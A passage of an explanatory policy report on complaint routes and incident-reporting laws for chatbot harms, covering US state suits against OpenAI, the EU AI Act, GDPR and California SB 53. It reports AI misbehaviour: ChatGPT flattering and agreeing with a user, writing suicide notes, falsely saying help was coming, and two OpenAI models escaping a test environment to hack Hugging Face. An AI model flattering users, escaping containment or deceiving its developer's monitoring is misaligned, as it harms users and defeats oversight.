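The states draw heavily on tests by advocacy groups. Florida cites the August 2025 study in which CCDH's researchers posed as teenagers, and survey work by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families. Oregon relies on Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT for Teens, a version that OpenAI introduced in August 2026. Rayfield said that no specific incident in Oregon had led him to sue and that the case arose from incidents across the country, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). His department keeps a Consumer Complaints Database, but its announcement, *AG Rayfield Launches "Keeping Kids Safe" Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026), refers to "multiple studies".

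Complaints may have mattered in ways the filings do not show. Agencies use them as leads, which they need not cite in court, and many similar complaints could persuade an official that a published study deserves attention. But the sources that Florida's lawyers did cite all drew on records of what ChatGPT had written, which the Utah complaint lacks. The families who sued had the conversations, and the researchers had deliberately produced their own. Allan Brooks had given his transcripts to others, and the state's lawyers cite Adler's finding that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86 percent of their exchanges and flattered him in 91 percent.

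Florida prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after reviewing the chat logs of a man who had shot and killed two people at Florida State University, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The prosecutors could read the conversation before deciding what to do, whereas an official reading Sentinel has only the complainant's summary.

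### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI replied to the October suits that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competing products lack, and that "no system can be perfect". It pointed to parental controls, reminders to take breaks and safeguards suited to a user's age. The company said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". It responded to the allegations about rogue models by telling reporters it was reviewing misaligned models and had found nothing close to the Hugging Face incident.

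The timing helps OpenAI to some extent. Fortune notes that all the allegations in the October suits may date from before the August release of ChatGPT for Teens. A company that has fixed a problem can argue that a court doesn't need to order a fix, though the company may still owe penalties for the earlier period.

Common Sense Media tested the new version, so its results help show whether the problem is fixed. Its researchers found that accounts registered to adults did not reliably switch to the teen protections, even when the tester said outright that they were 13. They also used accounts set up for 13-year-olds and linked to a parent to send 201 prompts that called for a crisis response. ChatGPT encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult in 94 percent of these tests, offered a crisis or medical resource in 74 percent, and named a crisis hotline in 23 percent.

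OpenAI can cite these numbers to argue that the chatbot nearly always steered a child toward some kind of help, which is much better than writing suicide notes, as it did for CCDH's fictional girl. Oregon can cite them to argue that a quarter of the children would have received no professional resource. The tests do not show how often real teenagers receive either response.

The findings on parental alerts may damage OpenAI more. Common Sense Media's researchers saw alerts on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics, but more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent at first produced none. "No system can be perfect" is a reasonable answer to a claim of unfairness, where a court weighs harm against benefit, but a weaker answer to a claim of deception, which depends on whether the product does what the company told parents it would do. OpenAI's position is stronger if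 it clearly explained the limits of the alerts. No court has ruled on these questions yet.

### Special forms, group complaints and Europe

A state could make complaints about AI more useful by creating a dedicated form for them. The Arizona attorney general's website has separate complaint forms for gasoline prices, tobacco and dry wells, but the menu beside *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI* lists none for AI. Someone harmed by a chatbot would have to use the general consumer form. A dedicated form could ask for the product, the date and a copy of the conversation, and could send urgent cases to a separate queue.

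Advocacy groups can also complain to agencies, and they are better equipped to do so than most individuals because they can run tests, keep the results and argue the law. In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a Washington nonprofit, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI and halt further commercial releases of GPT-4, then its newest model. By July, journalists had reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a long demand for records, although it is unclear whether the group's complaint prompted it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which has filed its own FTC complaints about other AI products, also follows the state cases. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) summarizes the relief Florida seeks, which includes an order that OpenAI comply with the state's ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Groups can choose representative, well-documented cases, but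 someone with an unusual harm may find that no group takes it up.

European consumer law is similar to the FTC Act and bans misleading and aggressive commercial practices, but data protection law gives individuals a stronger right to a response. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an authority that receives a complaint must tell the complainant about its progress and outcome, and the complainant can go to court if three months pass without an update. In March 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed such a complaint for a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. Because the law protects personal data, it suits complaints about false statements about real people much better than complaints about dangerous advice to users. A European mother in the Utah woman's position might have been entitled to a reply, but only if she had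 presented her son's medical crisis as a data protection problem.

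## Complaints to technology regulators

The FTC can compel records from OpenAI, but it would need people who could interpret them. Supporters of specialist technology regulators want complaints to go to officials who interpret such records every day. A regulator with engineers can test a model, read its training records and recognize a poor explanation from the company. Lawmakers can also ban a specific behavior by AI systems, which avoids arguments about whether it counts as a deceptive trade practice.

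The main example is Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, which lets anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, a national body that enforces EU product rules. For most large chatbots, that role belongs to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models (models usable for many tasks) and many of the products built on them. The Office has strong powers to investigate AI systems, but it can use them only to enforce the Act, which forbids much less than an injured user might expect.

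### Filing with the AI Office

In the summer of 2026, the European Commission published a page explaining how its AI Act Complaint Tool works. According to PPC Land, an advertising industry news site, the page was last updated on July 31, two days before most of the Act began to apply, but the Commission has not said when the tool opened. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists consumers, affected individuals, companies and public interest organizations among those who may use it. The complainant does not have to be the person harmed, so a mother could complain about what a chatbot told her son.

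People filing a complaint must give their name, their contact details, the country where the incident happened and a detailed description of the alleged infringement. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. Only people with a professional connection to a provider or deployer can report anonymously, through a separate whistleblower tool. The Commission promises confidentiality, but having to give a name may still deter people from reporting their own psychosis or their child's self-harm. The contact details let an official write back and ask for the date or the transcript, both of which the Utah complaint lacked.

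Each complainant receives a reference number, and the Office tells people if their complaint falls outside its remit. It may then refer the complaint to a national market surveillance authority or a body that protects fundamental rights, but only if it thinks a referral is appropriate and the complainant has agreed beforehand. This is better service than the FTC offers, although the Commission does not promise to reply by a set date.

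The form excludes complaints about other EU laws, national laws and Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which contain the duties of companies that make general-purpose models. For the most advanced models, these duties include testing for and reducing systemic risks. A company that builds its product on someone else's model can complain about a breach of these articles through a separate European Commission channel, but an ordinary user cannot.

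This division makes little sense from the user's side. The sycophancy of April 2025 came from training, but a user who suspected careless training would have had no form for reporting it. To use the complaints tool, that user would have had to describe the problem as something the chatbot did and match it to another article of the Act.

### Which chatbots the Office covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Office's jurisdiction in July 2026. Article 75 now gives the Office exclusive authority over two groups of AI systems. The first covers products built on a general-purpose model by the same company or corporate group that made the model. The second covers AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act. National authorities keep authority over some products in the first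 group, including those used in critical infrastructure, law enforcement, finance and the courts.

| Product | Reason | Who supervises it under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI makes the model and the product | AI Office |
| Claude | Anthropic makes the model and the product | AI Office |
| Google's Gemini app | Google makes the model and the product | AI Office |
| Meta's assistant inside Facebook or Instagram | It is part of a very large platform | AI Office |
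| A companion app built on another company's model | Different companies make the model and the product | National authority |
| A shop's customer service bot built on another company's model | Different companies make the model and the product | National authority |

For some products, it is harder to tell which regulator is responsible. Microsoft's Copilot has long relied on OpenAI's models. The Office would supervise Copilot inside Bing, a designated search engine, but a national authority could supervise a separate Copilot app running on an OpenAI model. Users of a companion app may not know whose model it runs on. The Office can refer complaints, which helps only if there is a national authority to receive them. Denmark had not appointed one when the Act began to apply, and so had no national complaint route, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej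 mangler* (2026).

ChatGPT falls into both groups. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated it a very large online search engine, ending the uncertainty that Brandstätter had reported the previous autumn. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the extra duties apply by January 2027 and include assessing risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that most people use ChatGPT mainly for chat, and that the chat function's status under the DSA is unsettled. This matters less under the AI Act, where the Office has authority simply because OpenAI makes both the model and the product.

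But the designation could complicate a complaint. In the preamble to the July amendments, the European Parliament and Council call the company's risk assessments and audits under the DSA the "first point of entry" for assessing AI in a designated service. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act, but an official with a difficult complaint about ChatGPT could reasonably wait for OpenAI's first risk assessment. Under the preamble, information obtained under one of the two laws may be used to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The Commission could therefore hold evidence about ChatGPT's effects on mental health that its own AI Office is not allowed to use against OpenAI.

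### What a user can allege

A complaint must concern an infringement of the EU AI Act, and few of the Act's provisions apply to most chatbots. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the wording after the July changes.

Among the practices Article 5 bans, manipulation and exploiting vulnerability come closest to describing harm done through conversation. The manipulation ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must aim to distort a person's behavior, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The vulnerability ban covers systems that exploit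 a person's age, disability or particular social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion of behavior and actual or likely significant harm.

Complainants will have trouble with the word "purposefully". ChatGPT reportedly told the Pennsylvania user to rest because human help was coming. If that account is accurate, the likely harm was serious. But nobody at OpenAI seems to have planned the falsehood, and a chatbot that invents a support team may only be producing plausible text. The user could argue that the ban covers a technique's effect as well as its objective, but an investigator would still have to decide whether an unplanned falsehood is a purposeful technique.

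Since December 2, 2026, Article 5 has also banned AI systems that generate realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, or that generate child sexual abuse material. A company breaks the ban if it designed the system for this purpose. It also breaks the ban if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the company lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and "to correct observed or reported misuse". A single image may therefore not establish a breach, but ignored reports can help to do so. This makes it useful to report a fake image to the developer as well as the regulator, since the developer's failure to respond becomes part of the case.

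The ban targets companies and other professional users. The Act's definition of "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional use, so it does not cover a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home, although criminal law may well apply. The classmate could complain about the app but might not know which app made the picture, just as the Philadelphia police could not tell what had written their false tip.

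Article 50 requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The company must give this information by the first interaction, so a user could complain about a companion app that passes itself off as human. Compliance is less clear if an app displays a notice on its opening screen but the character insists three weeks later that it is a real woman. The user could argue that the design no longer informs people, and the company could reply that it gave the notice on time.

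Many harms fit none of these provisions. The Act contains no general rule that a chatbot must be safe or accurate. Its main requirements on accuracy, risk management and human oversight apply to high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring or medical devices, and a general chatbot is not normally one of them. Even for high-risk systems, the July amendments postponed those requirements to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Under Article 82, an authority can order changes to a system that complies with the Act and is still dangerous, but only if the system is high-risk. Someone injured by a chatbot's wrong advice about a drug dose, with no manipulation or exploitation involved, may therefore have no infringement to name on the form.

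### The Utah complaint, moved to France

If the events in Utah had happened in France in the autumn of 2026, the mother could have complained directly to the Office in Brussels, because it has jurisdiction over ChatGPT. She would have given her name, the country and an account of the advice, but would not have needed OpenAI's telephone number. She would then have received a reference number.

The Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability fits her complaint better than its requirement to disclose that a chatbot is an AI, because nothing in the complaint suggests that her son thought he was talking to a human. The Act's preamble uses another EU law's definition of disability, which includes long-term mental impairments. A chronic psychotic illness would probably qualify, but a first breakdown might not, and she does not say in the complaint what the medication was for.

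She would also have to show that ChatGPT exploited the condition. OpenAI could argue that the chatbot was too agreeable with everyone and did not single out people who were ill. Her best reply would be that the ban covers effects as well as objectives, and that the preamble does not require an intention to cause significant harm. A careful official would probably still want evidence of more than disproportionate harm to vulnerable people, because many products cause that. Evidence of internal warnings would help her, as it would in an FTC case.

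The mother also did not report whether her son had stopped his medication, only that ChatGPT was advising him to. This matters because Article 5 requires the distortion of behavior to be the system's aim or its actual effect, although the resulting harm need only be likely. The conversation and some account of what the son did afterward could show whether this requirement was met. Without them, the Office would have little more than a plausible suspicion.

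The DSA may suit this harm better. Once the new duties apply, OpenAI must assess and reduce ChatGPT's risks to mental well-being, and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for applying them to the chat function as a system related to search. Only users of the service and organizations they authorize can complain about breaches of the DSA to a national Digital Services Coordinator, so the son might have to complain himself. The complaint would concern how OpenAI manages risk across all its users. Neither law gives the mother a way to get the advice stopped that day.

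### What a complaint sets in motion

Under Article 75a, the Office needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach before it opens a formal investigation, but it may use its powers "following a complaint" before then. It could therefore ask OpenAI for the French conversation to find out whether there was anything to investigate.

A company may decline a simple request for information from the Office, but it can be fined if it gives an incorrect or misleading answer. If the Office makes the request by formal decision, the company must answer, and it can also be fined for an incomplete answer. The Office can also order a company to provide access to an AI system, explain it and keep relevant records. It can enter business premises in the EU, copy data, question staff and bring in outside experts. With these powers, an investigator could send the son's messages to the same version of ChatGPT many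 times and ask the engineers why it answered as it did.

If the Office finds a breach, it can fine the company and order it to comply. The maximum fine is the higher of €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, and the higher of €15 million or 3 percent for most other infringements. A company that resists an inspection or ignores an order can face further penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The fines go to the EU budget, so a family that wants compensation has to sue.

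All these powers are optional. Article 85 requires authorities to take complaints into account in their supervision and to handle them under their own procedures, but it does not require the AI Office to investigate a complaint, decide it or explain why it has done neither. The Office has to reach an outcome only if it opens proceedings. It must then find a breach, accept binding commitments from the company or close the case by a decision. The company has a right to see the preliminary findings and respond, but the complainant has no stated right to do so and no stated role in negotiating commitments.

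National authorities get better treatment than complainants. If a national authority sends the Office a reasoned request to look into a product, the Office must reply within four months, saying either that it intends to act or why it will not. A complainant can try to persuade a national authority to make such a request but cannot insist on it. Lawmakers apparently thought the Office could give reasons for inaction within a fixed time. A reasoned reply to every complainant would take far more staff, because there are only 27 member states and there could be many thousands of complainants, though short replies that each gave a reason would take fewer.

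### A stronger right to an answer

EU data protection law starts from the individual's complaint, while the AI Act treats a complaint mainly as information for the regulator. The difference is clearest when the authority does not respond.

| | AI Act complaint to the AI Office | Data protection complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Who may complain? | Any person or organization | The person whose data is at issue, or a nonprofit acting for them |
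| What must the authority do? | Take the complaint into account | Investigate to the extent appropriate |
| Must it report the outcome? | No general duty stated | Yes |
| What if it stays silent? | No specific remedy stated | The complainant can go to court after three months without news |

If the AI Office ignores a complaint, the complainant can go to the European Ombudsman, who examines maladministration by EU institutions but cannot force the Office to act. Under data protection law, a complainant can also ask a court to review the authority's decision. Advocacy groups regularly use these rights. noyb, the Austrian group behind the complaint about ChatGPT's false murder story, has also filed five complaints against Scale AI over its treatment of workers who help train AI, which it describes in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*.

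This stronger procedure does not cover the medical advice, and if the French mother's son were an adult, he would normally have to make any complaint about his data himself. The AI Act lets her complain about harm to someone else but gives her little control over what happens next. Even with a right to updates, complainants can wait years for a decision in data protection cases against large technology companies.

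### The first four months

No Article 85 complaint about a chatbot, or decision based on one, appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that people are not complaining, because the Office treats complaints as confidential and has to publish only decisions that come at the end of proceedings. Proceedings would rarely finish within four months. Complainants can publicize their own cases, but someone with a painful family story has good reasons not to.

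On August 24, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to makers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests began enforcement of those companies' duties, a part of the Act that users cannot complain about through the tool.

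Staffing may limit what the EU AI Office does with complaints. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before its enforcement powers took effect. Other officials can read complaints, but the unit's staff are presumably best able to test whether a reported behavior is real. The July amendments require adequate resources for the Office, subject to the EU's normal budget process.

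The EU AI Office has five years to impose a fine, counted from the infringement or from the end of a continuing one. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. This would let the Office punish a company even after a long delay, but a fine imposed years later does little for a complainant who needs a dangerous behavior to stop.

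### Australia, Britain and China

Australia's eSafety Commissioner, an online safety regulator, is better suited to urgent cases. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, people can report the cyberbullying of a child, serious abuse of an adult or the sharing of an intimate image without consent, including an image made with AI. The Commissioner can order a service to remove the material, usually within 24 hours. For bullying and abuse, the victim must normally complain to the service first. This works well for posted images, because removing them ends at least part of the harm, but a private chatbot conversation contains nothing to remove. Industry codes that took effect in March 2026 fill part of this gap by requiring chatbot companies to protect children from sexual content and material encouraging self-harm or suicide. Users can complain to eSafety about breaches. The Utah son might have benefited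 if he was a child, but probably not if he was an adult.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, accepts complaints about online services but does not resolve individual cases. Like the FTC, it uses them to decide what to look into. Approved organizations can also bring a "super-complaint" about a widespread problem, to which Ofcom must respond. Ofcom can act on only some chatbot harms, because the Online Safety Act 2023 mainly covers services where users share content or search the web. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X after reports that people were using the chatbot Grok to make and share sexualized images of others. It later said it could not investigate the creation of such images on Grok's standalone service because of how the law applied to chatbots. The government announced in February that it would close this gap. Until it does, Ofcom may be able to act on a report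 about one part of a product but not another.

In China, interim measures that took effect in August 2023 require providers of generative AI services to the public to run an accessible complaints channel, publish their procedure and response times, and tell people the result. Users can also report a provider to the authorities. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the problem (by retraining the model if necessary), and report the matter to the government. On paper, a Chinese user has a clearer right to a reply from the developer than a European user has from the AI Office. But illegal content in China includes banned political speech, so the channel that receives reports of dangerous medical advice also receives reports of dissent. A person who had discussed politics with a chatbot would have reason to hesitate before handing over the conversation, even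 to report an unrelated harm.

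## Incident reports that companies must file

On July 16, 2026, the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, the public learned where the agent came from, when OpenAI announced that two of its models had escaped a test environment and carried out the attack. A developer can search its own logs, but people who complain to a regulator usually know even less about what happened than Hugging Face did.

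Supporters of mandatory reporting want the law to make use of what companies know. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that companies know far more than governments about AI and its risks, and may be reluctant to disclose serious events unless the law requires it. Under a reporting duty, a company must investigate and tell an authority what it found, and it faces a fine if it doesn't report. Such a duty can also bring to light harms that no outsider could trace, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

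In July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted rules requiring companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since enacted their own, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. These laws differ greatly in which harms a company must report, and most would not require it to report an injury to a single chatbot user.

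### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report any serious incident involving those systems to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. If the AI Office supervises the product, the provider must report the incident to the Office instead.

The provider must report an incident immediately after establishing a causal link between it and the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", meaning a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. A provider that lacks some of the facts may file an incomplete report and finish it later.

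After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), these can include recalling the product or banning its sale. The authority may also decide that the risk justifies neither. A company's report still obliges the authority to act by a fixed date, unlike a victim's complaint under Article 85.

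The European Commission's draft guidance from September 2025 treats an indirect causal link between an AI system and a harm as enough. Latham & Watkins give the example of a patient who is harmed after a doctor relies on an AI system's incorrect medical analysis. But A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that companies would have to report breaches of fundamental rights only when they are significant and large in scale. A company might therefore not have to report that its hiring system unlawfully rejected a single applicant.

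The Act required the Commission to issue this guidance by August 2, 2025. The Commission published the draft about eight weeks late and, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), took comments until November 7. Its proposal to amend the Act, made later that month and available on IPEX, an EU parliamentary database, still listed the guidance as under preparation. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.

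### How a user's message can start the clock

Article 73 does not restrict how a provider becomes aware of an incident, so a message from a member of the public can be enough. Suppose that in January 2028 a company begins selling a system that sorts emergency calls by urgency, a high-risk use listed in the Act. On March 3 the system gives low priority to a call from a man having a stroke. The ambulance arrives late, and he survives with lasting damage. His daughter writes to the company three days later.

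| Date in 2028 | Event | Consequence under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| March 6 | The company reads the daughter's message | The 15-day period begins |
| March 10 | Engineers find that the system probably misjudged the call | The company must report immediately |
| March 17 | Seven days have passed since the report | The authority must have taken appropriate measures |
| March 21 | The 15-day period ends | Last day to report if the engineers had found nothing conclusive |

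If the daughter had written that her father had died, the company would have had to report the death as soon as it suspected a link, and by March 16 at the latest.

The time limit for reporting might also start before she writes. The emergency service is the system's deployer, the Act's term for an organization that uses an AI system in its work. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, and the time limit can run from when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, "where applicable". A private person who uses a chatbot at home has no such duty.

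The company could dispute the starting date, because Article 73 does not specify whether a company becomes aware of an incident when a message arrives, when an employee reads it or when someone has checked it. The daughter can make that dispute harder to win by stating the date, the injury and her reason for suspecting the system, rather than only calling it dangerous. She could also send the same account to the national authority as a complaint, which would give an official a reason to question the company if it filed no report.

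### Few companies to bind before December 2027

Article 73 formally began to apply on August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable*. The July 2026 amendments did not change that date. They postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that duties the amendments do not address keep their original dates.

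But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. They apply from December 2, 2027, to systems the Act lists by use, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, Article 73 probably binds few or no companies.

The preamble to the amendments, on EUR-Lex, is consistent with this reading but does not confirm it. Lawmakers justify the postponement there by citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, without mentioning Article 73. This reading is stronger than the opposing argument that lawmakers left the article alone on purpose and that a hiring system is already high-risk in substance. The opposing argument would require companies to report on a legal category that does not yet apply, and in member states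 that had not yet set up an authority, nobody could have received the report.

Many systems will remain exempt after those dates, because a high-risk system already on the market comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole model line, so a company that lawfully sold one unit before the relevant date can keep selling identical ones. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change. If the company in the example had launched its product in November 2027 and not changed the design, it might have had no duty to report the stroke.

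An ordinary chatbot will usually fall outside Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which covers high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* summarizes the high-risk uses, which are in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A chatbot sold for general conversation does not normally become high-risk just because one employer uses it to reject job applicants.

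A company could lose this protection by promoting a chatbot for diagnosing illness, because the product might then count as a medical device, and some medical devices are high-risk. Even then, most injuries would not have to be reported under Article 73. For medical devices, the article requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own system for reporting injuries.

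### The duty that already covers large chatbots

Since August 2025, the companies behind the largest chatbots have had a separate duty under Article 55 to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The article applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls in this category.

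The definition of a serious incident is the same as in Article 73, so serious harm to one person's health can qualify. If ChatGPT had made the Utah woman's son gravely ill and the family had lived in France, OpenAI would probably have had to report it.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, defines "without undue delay" as specific numbers of days, counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

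| Harm | Latest first report under the Code |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission has published a template for these reports. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the template makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This removes one reason for a company's lawyers to advise against filing.

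Under the Code, companies should also look for incidents, including in news coverage, social media and incident databases. They should make it easier for users and other outsiders to report serious incidents to the company or the authorities. But the Code does not prescribe a reporting form, require a reply or set a time limit for reading what users send, so a company could argue that a thumbs-down button is enough.

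Following the Code is optional. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may demonstrate compliance in other ways, and Meta declined to sign the Code. Companies that don't follow it must still meet the duty in Article 55. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company that breaches this duty intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is the same as for most other breaches of the Act, and would be €600 million for a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion.

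Two gaps remain for users. If a companion app runs on another company's model, the model's maker has the duty to report, but the app's operator receives the messages from users and might not pass them on. A user who suspects that a developer has hidden a serious incident cannot report it through the AI Office's complaint tool, because the tool excludes complaints about Article 55.

### California's SB 53

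California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, recognizes four kinds:

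- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

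A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct by a model, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers. Late amendments cut this maximum from $10 million and limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

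The Utah case fits none of the four kinds of incident. Nobody had stolen the model's weights, ChatGPT had not escaped OpenAI's control or deceived the company, and the danger was to one family. Even if the son had died after following the advice, OpenAI probably would not have had to report it to California. A thousand separate deaths of this kind might not have to be reported either, because the threshold of 50 people applies to a single incident.

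### The public's entrance

The law also required Cal OES to let the public report critical safety incidents. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and the public can file reports confidentially. Someone outside a company can therefore tell the state about an incident that the company has not reported.

Cal OES "shall review" reports from developers but "may review" those from the public, according to the text on CounselStack, a legal database. Members of the public have no right to a reply. The portal accepts only the four kinds of incident, so a parent complaining about a chatbot's advice would have to go to the attorney general's consumer office.

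Cal OES does not appear to have published how many reports the portal has received in 2026, from whom or with what result. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, so journalists cannot obtain them the way they obtained complaints from the FTC. Starting January 1, 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual summary with anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. If officials choose not to review the public's reports, the summary does not have to include those reports.

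The Hugging Face break-in was the law's first prominent test. Three of the four kinds of incident did not apply, because the attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena examined the fourth and found every part of it open to dispute. The models may have deceived OpenAI, or they may have just used every available means to finish their task. The test was meant to measure their hacking skill, which is not the same as eliciting deception. The hardest part to show was that a break-in with limited losses demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

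State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called its failure to cover the hack a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

A wider definition would not by itself produce informative reports. Under SB 53, a developer must give the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena list details of the Hugging Face attack that such a report could omit, including how OpenAI detected it, how quickly it warned those affected and whether it had seen similar behavior before. They want states to have the power to demand these details.

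### New York and companion chatbots

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law. New York gives companies 72 hours to report one, and its law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The shorter deadline helps in an emergency, but it doesn't help someone whose injury falls outside the definition.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, covers harms closer to those that users describe. It applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs through humanlike conversation. Since January 2026, operators have had to maintain a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 1, 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts.

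A count of referrals is hard to interpret because a rise could mean that more users were in distress, that the chatbot had become better at noticing distress or that the product had gained customers. The count also leaves out the most worrying cases, in which the chatbot missed the danger or made it worse. However, the law lets a person injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so someone with a saved conversation does not have to wait for an agency to act.

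| Law | What the company reports | Deadline | In practice from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | January 2026 |
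| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| California SB 243 | Crisis referrals and safety protocols | Yearly | July 2027 |

### Who decides that the product caused the harm

Critics of these laws object that the company decides whether its own product caused the harm. The wording of the EU AI Act gives them some support, since it defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. A company that does not believe its chatbot contributed to a breakdown can therefore claim that it was never aware of a serious incident and that the reporting deadline never began.

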